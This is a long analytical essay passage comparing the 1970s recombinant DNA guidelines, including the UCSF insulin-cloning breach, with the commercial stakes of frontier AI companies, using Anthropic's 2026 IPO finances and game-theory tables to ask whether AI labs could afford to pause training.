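In mid-January NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322 but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer telephoned Rodriguez from Miami with the news, and Rodriguez telephoned Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, and he began cloning the rat insulin gene. His colleague Peter Seeburg used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

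On 4 February the researchers learned at a laboratory meeting that NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones after that, but they kept growing and analysing the ones they had. The university's safety committee later said it could find no satisfactory explanation for this. On 1 March an NIH official told Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, that nobody could use pBR322 yet. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene.

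William Rutter, who headed the department, discussed the problem by telephone with NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that he meant to convey what had happened without creating a need for formal disclosure. On 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. NIH certified a different plasmid on 18 April, and Ullrich used it to clone the gene again. Rutter and Goodman announced the achievement at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach.

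The public learned of it only on 30 September, from Nicholas Wade's report in *Science*. The researchers destroyed the bacteria six weeks after the February meeting, although the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) repeated their claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error.

Much more came out in the 1990s, when the university and Lilly fought over the insulin patents. Cook-Deegan reprints part of the trial judge's 1995 decision, which found that the researchers had knowingly broken the Guidelines after 4 February. They had destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA. The judge also found that the paper they sent to *Science* on 9 May, three weeks after NIH certified the replacement plasmid, used data from the forbidden one. He relied here on expert evidence from Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival team at Harvard.

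On 9 March, eight days after the NIH official had explained his position to him, Goodman told Lilly that he had a rat clone. Three days later he met representatives of Genentech, who offered money for salaries and equipment, shares in the company and a consultancy. On 15 March he told Genentech that the gene was in the uncertified plasmid, and wrote in his notes, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that November that commercial interests had not spurred the experiments. The judge found that commercial interests, closely tied to Genentech, had driven the continued use of the results.

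These findings came from a lawsuit in which Lilly stood to gain by discrediting the university. The trial judge held the patents unenforceable, and the university appealed (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, 1997). Cook-Deegan, who wrote before the appeal court ruled, noted that several facts were still in dispute. However, Goodman's notes date from the time of the events and are harder to explain away than later testimony.

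The commercial stakes probably did more to prolong and conceal the breach than to cause it. Ullrich started too soon because he misunderstood a telephone message during a scientific race, and nothing in the judge's findings shows that companies were pressing him in January. Once he had the gene, it was worth a great deal to Genentech and Lilly, and an honest report to NIH could have jeopardised both a patent and a deal.

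The danger was slight. Tests completed that May indicated that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and NIH certified it in July. But Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had broken in the spring, when Congress was considering its strictest bills, legislators might have concluded that they could not trust scientists to regulate themselves.

The other known violation was worse and had no evident commercial motive. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a serious blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told both that he would not use it. His university's review committee had been examining his proposal for fourteen months, and he had resisted outside review to keep his ideas from scientific competitors. Cline resigned as head of his department, and NIH ended several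 of his grants.

### Ten litres, and the loosening of the rules

The version of the Guidelines that NIH issued in November 1980 still prohibited cultures of more than ten litres. This limit affected factories far more than laboratories, because academics could do a great deal of research with smaller cultures, but a company that wanted to sell insulin needed larger ones.

The concern about scale went back to Asilomar. A working group there had distinguished industrial production from research, using insulin as its example, because a factory would grow very large numbers of bacteria whose products might harm the public. It recommended that nobody attempt such production until someone had shown that the bacteria would be harmless even if they escaped.

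Lilly had started work on insulin before the government had any rules for production on this scale. Irving Johnson, its vice-president for research, described the steps taken to get large-scale work accepted in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983). They evidently worked, since trials in people began in 1980, and by the time the paper appeared in February 1983 the insulin was the first commercial health care product made with recombinant DNA. Where the Guidelines threatened to keep a product off the market, the limit gave way. Regulators were probably both satisfied about safety and reluctant to block a useful drug.

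The rules for research loosened over the same years:

| Date | Change to the Guidelines |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH exempts many experiments that it now judges harmless, reduces containment for others and creates a procedure for further revision |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for some experiments in K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | NIH lowers containment again and changes what researchers must report |
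| July 1981 | NIH exempts research using K-12 |
| April 1982 | NIH simplifies the rules but keeps them mandatory for institutions that it funds |

Companies had a voice in revising the Guidelines, and Fredrickson's staff met drug firms in 1978 to discuss their problems with the proposed changes. But Fredrickson thought the Guidelines had clearly needed revising within six months of their appearance, mainly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts thought it unlikely that anyone could make K-12 cause an epidemic.

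University scientists also pushed for some of the largest changes. In April 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules binding on institutions with NIH funding.

Evidence of safety and the prospect of profit arrived together, so the timing doesn't show which of them explains the relaxation of the rules. NIH did relax the rules most for K-12, where the evidence of safety was strongest, and in November 1980 it still prohibited experiments with genes for potent toxins. But K-12 was also the strain that everyone wanted to use, and drug companies had little reason to want the toxin genes. Johnson ended the summary of his 1983 paper by suggesting that economic conditions and the supply of investment capital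 might well control commercial applications from then on, and he did not mention safety rules as a limit.

### Accepting precautions and stopping work

Between 1976 and 1982, companies agreed to conditions under which they could continue their work. Nobody asked Genentech to give up cloning genes or Lilly to stop selling the insulin it extracted from animals. Companies paid for secure facilities, accepted some delay and risked showing confidential information to a government committee. In return, their neighbours were less likely to picket, and they got a better chance with the FDA and some protection if an accident led to a lawsuit. A firm could find this arrangement worthwhile even if it thought the hazards were imaginary.

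Companies came closest to stopping during the moratorium itself. Johnson wrote that Lilly, a large company with an obvious interest in bacterial insulin, had halted its recombinant DNA work until after the Asilomar conference, as had other organisations. But if Berg was right about how little industry knew of the technique, Lilly can't have had much work to halt. Its existing insulin business carried on as before. When some members of Congress proposed something closer to a compulsory stop, drug manufacturers lobbied against legislation.

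This history weakens the premise that restraint held in 1974 because little money was at stake. The academics' voluntary agreement was fading by 1976, before commerce had much influence, and Cline's case shows that a scientist could flagrantly break the rules to be first. Most companies followed rules they could legally have ignored, so accepting precautions did not require low commercial stakes. Low stakes may still have been necessary for a halt, since no company in these years had to choose between a halt and its main source of income.

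The broader claim that commerce defeats restraint is too simple for the same reason. Commercial interest encouraged caution where an accident or a scandal would have hurt a company more than the precautions did. At UCSF, where candour threatened a patent and a valuable deal, commercial interest encouraged concealment, even though the researchers depended on NIH grants. A frontier AI company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it is doing roughly what the biotechnology companies did. A company that stopped training more capable models would give up work on its next product, and Genentech and Lilly never had to do that to follow the Guidelines.

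## What is invested in frontier AI and who can press for a return

By mid-1976 investors had put $100,000 into Genentech, a little under $600,000 at today's prices. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. After adjusting for inflation, that is about 140,000 times as much. Frontier AI companies clearly have large commercial stakes. How much those stakes hinder a pause depends on what they consist of and on whether the people who would lose money can influence the company's decision.

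### The sums involved

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Some raised their plans later in the year. Most of this money goes on data centres and chips, but not all of it is for frontier AI, because the data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers.

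There is no separate figure for NIH's spending on recombinant DNA in 1974, but all American life-science research cost $2,264 million in 1967, which gives a rough ceiling. Consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1967, so that is about $22.6 billion today. The four companies planned to spend about 32 times as much in a single year ($725 billion ÷ $22.6 billion). Research budgets grew between 1967 and 1974, but recombinant DNA was a small part of biology, so the real gap must be far wider.

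Among companies that work almost entirely on AI, Anthropic has published the firmest figures, because it had to disclose its accounts to investors in a prospectus before selling them shares. It published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

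Anthropic roughly breaks even on its operations. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is mainly an accounting charge, and little of it was cash. The charge arose because Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and those notes became more valuable as the company did.

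OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Bloomberg reported the same month that it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If both reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are about the same size. Sam Altman of OpenAI called going public "ill-advised" this year. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company plans to wait until 2027 to see how investors receive Anthropic.

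### Six kinds of stake

People who say that AI companies have too much money at stake to pause may have any of these in mind:

- Sunk spending is money that has already gone and that no later decision can recover.
- Payments still owed are bills that fall due whether or not the company keeps developing new models. They include rent for computing capacity and repayments of debt.
- Current sales are what customers pay for existing models.
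- Expected growth is future revenue that investors have already counted on in the price they paid for shares.
- Market position is the company's standing against its rivals, including its hold on customers.
- Staff equity is the shares and share options that employees own.

### Money spent and money owed

Anthropic's sunk spending is surprisingly small. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. In roughly its first five years, it had spent about $9.4 billion more than its customers paid it.

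The cloud companies have done most of the spending. They build data centres and fill them with chips, and Anthropic rents the capacity. Google and Amazon have already spent the money for the buildings, while Anthropic still owes payments for using them. This difference matters when considering a pause because, in principle, a sensible manager ignores sunk costs and considers future payments.

The future payments are very large. By The Tech Portal's account of the amended prospectus, Anthropic has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the terms of the Amazon and SpaceXAI contracts, and thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the others:

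| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend |
|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place |
| Google | $111 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion for the use of Nvidia chips, until 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion |

These contracts come to about $459 billion, roughly half the larger total. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic owes at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business, and that the sum could nearly double if it included contracts that are only planned or that Anthropic could cancel. So perhaps half of the $895.4 billion would still be payable if the company changed course. Yeni Şafak describes the $417 billion as nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, but sales have grown so quickly that it is about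 six years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

A supplier can sue a customer that doesn't pay, or cut it off. But according to the Journal's report, Anthropic owes its main cloud suppliers money "regardless of actual usage", so they have no obvious reason to care whether it trains a new model on their chips.

Anthropic is not short of cash in the near term either. About $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. It held $131.8 billion at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its expected share of the IPO proceeds at about $79.4 billion, with the rest going to shareholders who sold. It raised a further $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These sums total about $237 billion, more than three times the coming year's commitments.

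Lenders have a different kind of power, because loan agreements commonly let them demand early repayment if a borrower breaks the terms. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below the grade that cautious investors usually require. Its customers mostly pay by usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Anthropic has therefore told investors that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Anthropic holds enough cash that a short pause would probably not lead to default, but a pause of several years might.

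### Suppliers who are also owners and rivals

Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price. They also rent it computing capacity, resell its models to their cloud customers and compete with it with their own models. Anthropic warned investors that a cloud provider could favour its own products in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity.

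It is hard to say which way a partner in this position would push. If Anthropic stopped training and Anthropic's share price fell, Google would lose as a shareholder, but it would gain customers for its own models and still collect its rent. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is also both a supplier and a competitor. Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports a widespread belief that they are SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, a few firms could hurt Anthropic badly by withdrawing their business, although their reasons might have little to do with a pause.

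### Customers, and shareholders who bought growth

Customers can press a company by leaving. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so current sales depend heavily on a steady supply of new ones. Yeni Şafak adds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the companies' own by only about four months. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Rivals kept releasing models throughout, so this evidence suggests what a company would lose by stopping alone, but it is weaker evidence of what customers would do if no company had a newer model to sell.

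Expected growth is the largest of the six stakes. A funding round in December 2025 valued Anthropic at $300 billion, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Less than a year later, the IPO price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. That is about 22 times its run rate, so shareholders have mostly paid for future sales. Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly raising the value to about $2 trillion before the price slipped back. Analysts' estimates ranged from a fair value of $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research.

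Anthropic itself has tried to lower investors' expectations. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the company as telling them that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. A pause in training would presumably lower those expectations much further.

Yet ordinary shareholders have almost no formal power to object. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public investors cannot outvote them. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have "zero voice in how the company is run".

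Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and cut the value of employees' pay in shares. Investors in a start-up that must raise new money every year or so can have what amounts to a veto, because they can decline to take part in the next round. Anthropic was in that position until recently. With about $237 billion available, it can put up with disappointed shareholders for longer, although thezvi expects it to need even more computing capacity than it has ordered.

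Anthropic's talk of restraint did not seem to deter investors much. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duty to consider the public benefit might lead some investors to discount its shares. In September, Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow down. Two months later, Anthropic raised both the price and the size of its offering from those initially proposed. Perhaps buyers thought a slowdown would protect the company's value, or did not expect one to happen.

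### Savers and the wider stock market

A much larger group would lose money if a pause lowered the value of AI companies in general. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI and that a third of American wealth depends on the same shares. These figures are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the whole stock market is about 83% of American wealth (33.3 ÷ 40), which leaves an implausibly small share for houses and everything else. The one-third figure probably covers all shares, not just those tied to AI. The New Republic reports that AI shares accounted for nearly three quarters of the 2026 gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

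The International Monetary Fund fears what Yeni Şafak calls a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected. Share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and suppliers would not receive the revenue AI companies had promised them. Savers have no say in whether Anthropic trains a model, but they vote, and a government that feared a market crash might press AI companies to continue development. A pause by one company would affect markets much less than a joint pause.

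### Employees

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. After the listing, most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell their shares, and founders and large holders up to 365. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. So until about May 2027, a fall in the share price could cost many employees money on shares they had not yet been allowed to sell.

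The usual way for employees to press a company is to leave, or threaten to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days. The dispute showed that employees can defeat a board that has the legal right to act, although it was not about a pause.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would fall if the petition succeeded. But the petition also says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone, so the signatures do not show that these employees would welcome a pause by their own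 employer.

### Companies with other sources of income

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, and Google also has a large cloud business. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. If sales of new models stopped for a year, Google and Meta could still pay their staff and suppliers out of other profits, without needing new investors to rescue them.

They still have reasons to want a return. They own many of the data centres that Anthropic rents, so more of their money is already sunk, and they may see AI as a threat to the businesses that pay for it. Both were also seeking outside money for data centres by the autumn of 2026, so they can no longer pay for everything from profits.

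Not all of their shareholders want faster spending. Moran reports that AI-linked shares had fallen somewhat in the weeks before Anthropic's debut, partly because investors worried about capital expenditure and wanted to see returns. Such investors might be glad if a company cancelled its next data centre. That would give the company a commercial reason to slow down, though the reason could disappear as soon as profits improved.

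### What directors may put ahead of profit

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law consider more than shareholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance those interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with the company's stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

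Directors who stopped a training run because they believed it dangerous would therefore have a good defence if shareholders sued. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a court will generally accept the balance directors strike if they are well informed, have no personal interest in the result, and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can enforce the duty to strike that balance, so members of the public cannot sue directors for choosing not to pause.

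Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect four of its seven directors. A board majority could refuse to release a model or replace the chief executive. In practice the founders probably matter more, since thezvi finds that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Founder control ends only if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, and then only after a 450-day transition.

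OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the business. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' finances, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop a release. But the events of 2023 cast doubt on how effective such powers are when employees and investors unite against the people who hold them.

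The law therefore does not require directors of the two companies that depend most on AI to put profit first. An executive who claims that a duty to shareholders rules out a pause is overstating that duty.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic's prospectus has about 93 pages on risks, compared with 38 in the one SpaceX issued before its own listing in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Long lists are common, according to Jay Ritter, an IPO expert consulted for CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warnings are therefore better evidence of what could happen than of what Anthropic intends to do.

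Several of them concern the cost of holding back. Yeni Şafak reports a warning that Anthropic's safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Anthropic also told investors that it might discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions. Revenue in the following quarter was still 47% higher than in the previous one, so the forced, temporary withdrawal evidently did the company no lasting harm.

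Other warnings concern the risks of not holding back. Anthropic said its models might improve faster than it could make them safe, which could lead to accidents and new regulation. A serious accident at any frontier company could turn the public and governments against all of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes another warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Shareholders who take these warnings seriously have a financial reason to want caution, much as fear of lawsuits moved the biologists at Asilomar. That reason is weaker if a company would be pausing alone, because it would bear the whole cost and could still suffer from a rival's accident.

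On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It will let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but it regards slowing development as something for the industry to do together. The growth that shareholders have paid for therefore depends on building better models, which a pause in training would stop.

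Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. He argued that the money made this easier. This is plausible because a company with founder control and enough cash to cover a few years of payments has more freedom than one that must please investors every few months. But Anthropic would still judge for itself when a model is safe enough, and the people making that judgement own a good deal of the company.

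## What a pause would cost one company, alone or together with its rivals

A company that stopped training new models for three months would still have its customers and the models it already sells. Its losses would depend largely on what its rivals did in the meantime. The argument's third premise, that pausing is too costly for any one company, can be tested with rough arithmetic that leaves out most of the enormous sums people usually cite.

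### Money already spent and money still going out

Sunk costs do not count toward the cost of a pause. If a company spent $50 billion on data centres last year, that money is gone whether the company trains a new model next month or waits. The spending may still influence the decision, because managers dislike admitting that a purchase was premature.

Other costs continue during a pause. A company that rents computing capacity owes the rent every month. One that borrowed $20 billion at 6% owes $100 million a month in interest. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so a company that owns $60 billion of chips with a useful life of five years loses about $1 billion a month, whether or not it uses them.

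The company must pay most of these bills whether or not it pauses, but a pause changes what it gets for them. Unused computing time cannot be recovered, and a company short of cash may not be able to pay for much of it. Adding the rent on idle chips to the revenue those chips would have earned, however, counts the same loss twice.

### A three-month pause in figures

Take an imaginary company with a run rate of $60 billion, a little below Anthropic's. It stops training its next model for three months, releases it three months late, and goes on selling its existing models. The other figures are assumptions, chosen to be round:

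- Without the pause, its run rate would rise by $5 billion a month and so double within a year. Anthropic has lately grown much faster than that.
- During the pause the run rate stands still. Afterwards it grows at the old pace, always three months behind.
- The company rents $4 billion of computing capacity a month and uses half of it for training. During the pause it sells half of the training capacity to customers for what it paid.
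- If rivals carry on, customers who provide 20% of its present revenue leave during the pause and stay away for the rest of the year.

Without the pause, the company would have taken in $90 billion over the twelve months from the pause's start. By the end of the third month, its annual run rate is $15 billion lower than it would have been. That shortfall costs $11.25 billion over the remaining nine months, and its buildup during the pause costs another $1.9 billion, so delayed growth costs about $13.1 billion in total. The company also loses customers worth $12 billion a year. They leave gradually over the first three months and are gone for the other nine, which costs $10.5 billion. The company recovers $3 billion by selling half of its idle training capacity, which it rented for $6 billion.

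If the company halts sales as well as training, it loses $15 billion from its existing business in three months and has nobody to sell spare capacity to. If rivals stay open, we assume that half its customers find another supplier and don't come back that year.

| Revenue lost in the first year, $ billion | Training stops, rivals continue | Training stops at every company | Training and sales stop, rivals continue | Training and sales stop at every company |
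|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed growth | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Existing sales halted | 0 | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Customers lost to rivals | 10.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Capacity sold to customers | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20.6 | 10.1 | 50.6 | 28.1 |
| Share of the year's revenue | 23% | 11% | 56% | 31% |

On these assumptions, a joint pause in training costs about half as much as a pause alone and a fifth as much as suspending all business alone. Counting no lost customers from a joint pause is a little optimistic, because some developers would probably stay outside any agreement. If models that anyone can download trail the leaders by only about four months, a three-month pause would let them almost catch up.

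On the other hand, the estimate of delayed growth may be too high, since businesses would keep finding uses for the models they already have. The figure also assumes that during the pause the company's chips sit idle or serve customers rather than train new models. If the company had finished training a model and only held back its release, it could start training the next one immediately and would lose less.

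The total cost to a company pausing alone depends most on the share of customers who leave. Varying that share between 5% and 50% moves the total from about $13 billion to $36 billion. Varying the monthly growth in run rate between $2.5 billion and $10 billion moves it from $14 billion to $34 billion. Reselling all of the company's training capacity rather than none changes the total by only $6 billion.

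The loss of customers matters even more after the first year. Suppose investors value the company at 20 times its run rate, or $1.2 trillion, and expect a return of 10% a year. Delaying all its future profits by three months lowers that value by roughly 2.5%, or $30 billion. Permanently losing a fifth of its customers lowers it by 20%, or $240 billion. A company that paused alone would bear both losses, $270 billion in total, while a joint pause would cost it only the $30 billion, about one-ninth as much. A 2.5% fall is small compared with the 34% by which Anthropic's shares opened above their offer price. A joint pause of a year would cost about 9%, which is harder to dismiss.

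Nobody knows whether customers who left during a pause would return. The lead has changed often, so customers evidently switch easily, and those who leave might return six months later for a better model. Anthropic's revenue also rose strongly in the quarter after it had to withdraw two models temporarily. A short pause would be expensive but survivable for one company if its customers returned. Otherwise, the third premise is right about a company acting alone.

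### How the belief about danger changes the game

A company deciding whether to pause compares the cost of pausing with the loss it expects if it carries on. Suppose that training through those three months, without waiting for better safeguards, creates an extra risk of a disaster that would destroy two competing companies, A and B, whichever of them caused it. Each is worth $1,200 billion, so a 10% risk costs each of them $120 billion on average.

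If both pause, each loses the $30 billion from delay. If both continue, each bears the $120 billion risk. If only A continues, it gains $240 billion from B's customers and bears the risk, which leaves it $120 billion ahead. B loses $30 billion from delay, $240 billion from lost customers and $120 billion from the risk. The table gives A's result and then B's, in billions of dollars:

| Danger of 10% | B pauses | B continues |
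|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −30, −30 | −390, +120 |
| A continues | +120, −390 | −120, −120 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies prefer a joint pause to a joint race, since losing $30 billion is better than losing $120 billion. Yet A does better by continuing whether B pauses or not. B can reason in the same way, so both continue.

Now suppose that both believe the danger is 30%, which makes the risk worth $360 billion to each:

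| Danger of 30% | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −30, −30 | −630, −120 |
| A continues | −120, −630 | −360, −360 |

If B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, because winning B's customers no longer makes up for the danger. If B continues, A still prefers to continue. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes: both companies pause, or both continue. Neither company wants to break a pause if it trusts the other to keep it.

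With these numbers, the change comes at a danger of 22.5%, where the $270 billion a company saves by continuing alone equals the expected loss. Below 2.5% there is no dilemma, because both companies would rather race than pause together. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar threshold. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so both do worse on average by playing safe unless each player's own risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

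The size of the companies does not affect these thresholds. If both were worth ten times as much, delay, lost customers and disaster would all cost ten times as much, and the switch would still come at 22.5%. Comparing Genentech's $100,000 with Anthropic's billions is therefore little help in predicting whether a company would pause. The decision depends on how much of its value the company would lose by pausing alone, compared with how much it expects to lose in a disaster.

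One exception is that the people who run these companies may care about harm that doesn't appear in the accounts, including their own deaths. If they treat a disaster as ten times worse than losing the company, the threshold falls to 2.25%. That extra harm doesn't grow with the company, so more money at stake would then make restraint somewhat harder.

### Which game are the companies playing?

Axios called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in July 2026, but the problem it described, that a company that slows down alone ends up worse off, exists in both tables. Which table fits depends on what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

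In January 2026, someone at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). He replied, "I think so." Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well, though he thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, they are in an assurance game. But they risk nothing by saying so when nobody expects every competitor to pause, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe that it would stop.

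Writers on competition between countries have had the same dispute. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, because the race is so dangerous that each state should prefer to hold back if the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma case for racing, arguing in part that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. These arguments work only for players who already think the danger is large, so a company that puts it at 5% can understand them and still want to cheat.

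The opposite view is that even an enormous danger may not persuade companies to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a great deal and everyone shares the catastrophe, and finds that players can race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The second table shows how this could happen. If A is certain that B will continue, the danger is the same whether or not A stops, so A's decision depends only on the $270 billion it would lose by stopping. Believing in the danger makes a joint pause possible, but each company must also believe that the other will keep to it.

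*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the general rule that a company should cooperate if its average result from cooperating is better than its average result from defecting, with both averages weighted by the chance that the other side cooperates. In the second table, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to pause. If the danger were 50%, a 45% chance would be enough. This need for confidence in a rival may be why executives who sincerely want a joint pause still don't begin one.

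Askell and her colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: greater confidence that others will cooperate, a larger benefit when all cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result when everyone defects. In the worked example, reducing the loss from cooperating alone seems the most promising. If only 5% of customers left for good instead of 20%, the companies would switch to an assurance game at a danger of 7.5%.

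In their paper, however, they use "cooperation" to mean something less demanding than a pause, in which companies maintain an acceptable level of spending on safety while still competing in research. For most of the argument, they assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this but treat it as the worst case, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

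### When the same companies meet again

The tables describe a single decision, but AI companies face similar decisions every few months, and a company that cheats once can expect its rivals to remember. This repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Call the result of joint restraint the reward, the result of cheating on a restrained rival the temptation, and the result when everyone races the punishment. Suppose that after one breach nobody ever holds back again. A company that keeps the agreement gets the reward in every round. One that cheats gets the temptation once and the punishment from then on. Patience is the value that a company places on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now, from 0 to 1. Keeping the agreement pays if

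patience ≥ (temptation − reward) ÷ (temptation − punishment).

In the first table the temptation is 120, the reward −30 and the punishment −120, so the company needs patience of at least 150 ÷ 240, or 0.625. A company that expects a return of 10% a year and makes this decision every three months has patience of about 0.98, which is easily enough. So even companies that would certainly cheat in a single round could keep a pause going for a long time. (The numbers shouldn't be taken too literally: if both companies raced at a 10% risk each quarter, they would have only a 28% chance of lasting three years.)

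The rule assumes that cheating is discovered after one round. If discovery takes two rounds, the cheat receives the temptation payoff twice, and the required patience rises to 0.79. If it takes four rounds, the required patience rises to 0.89.

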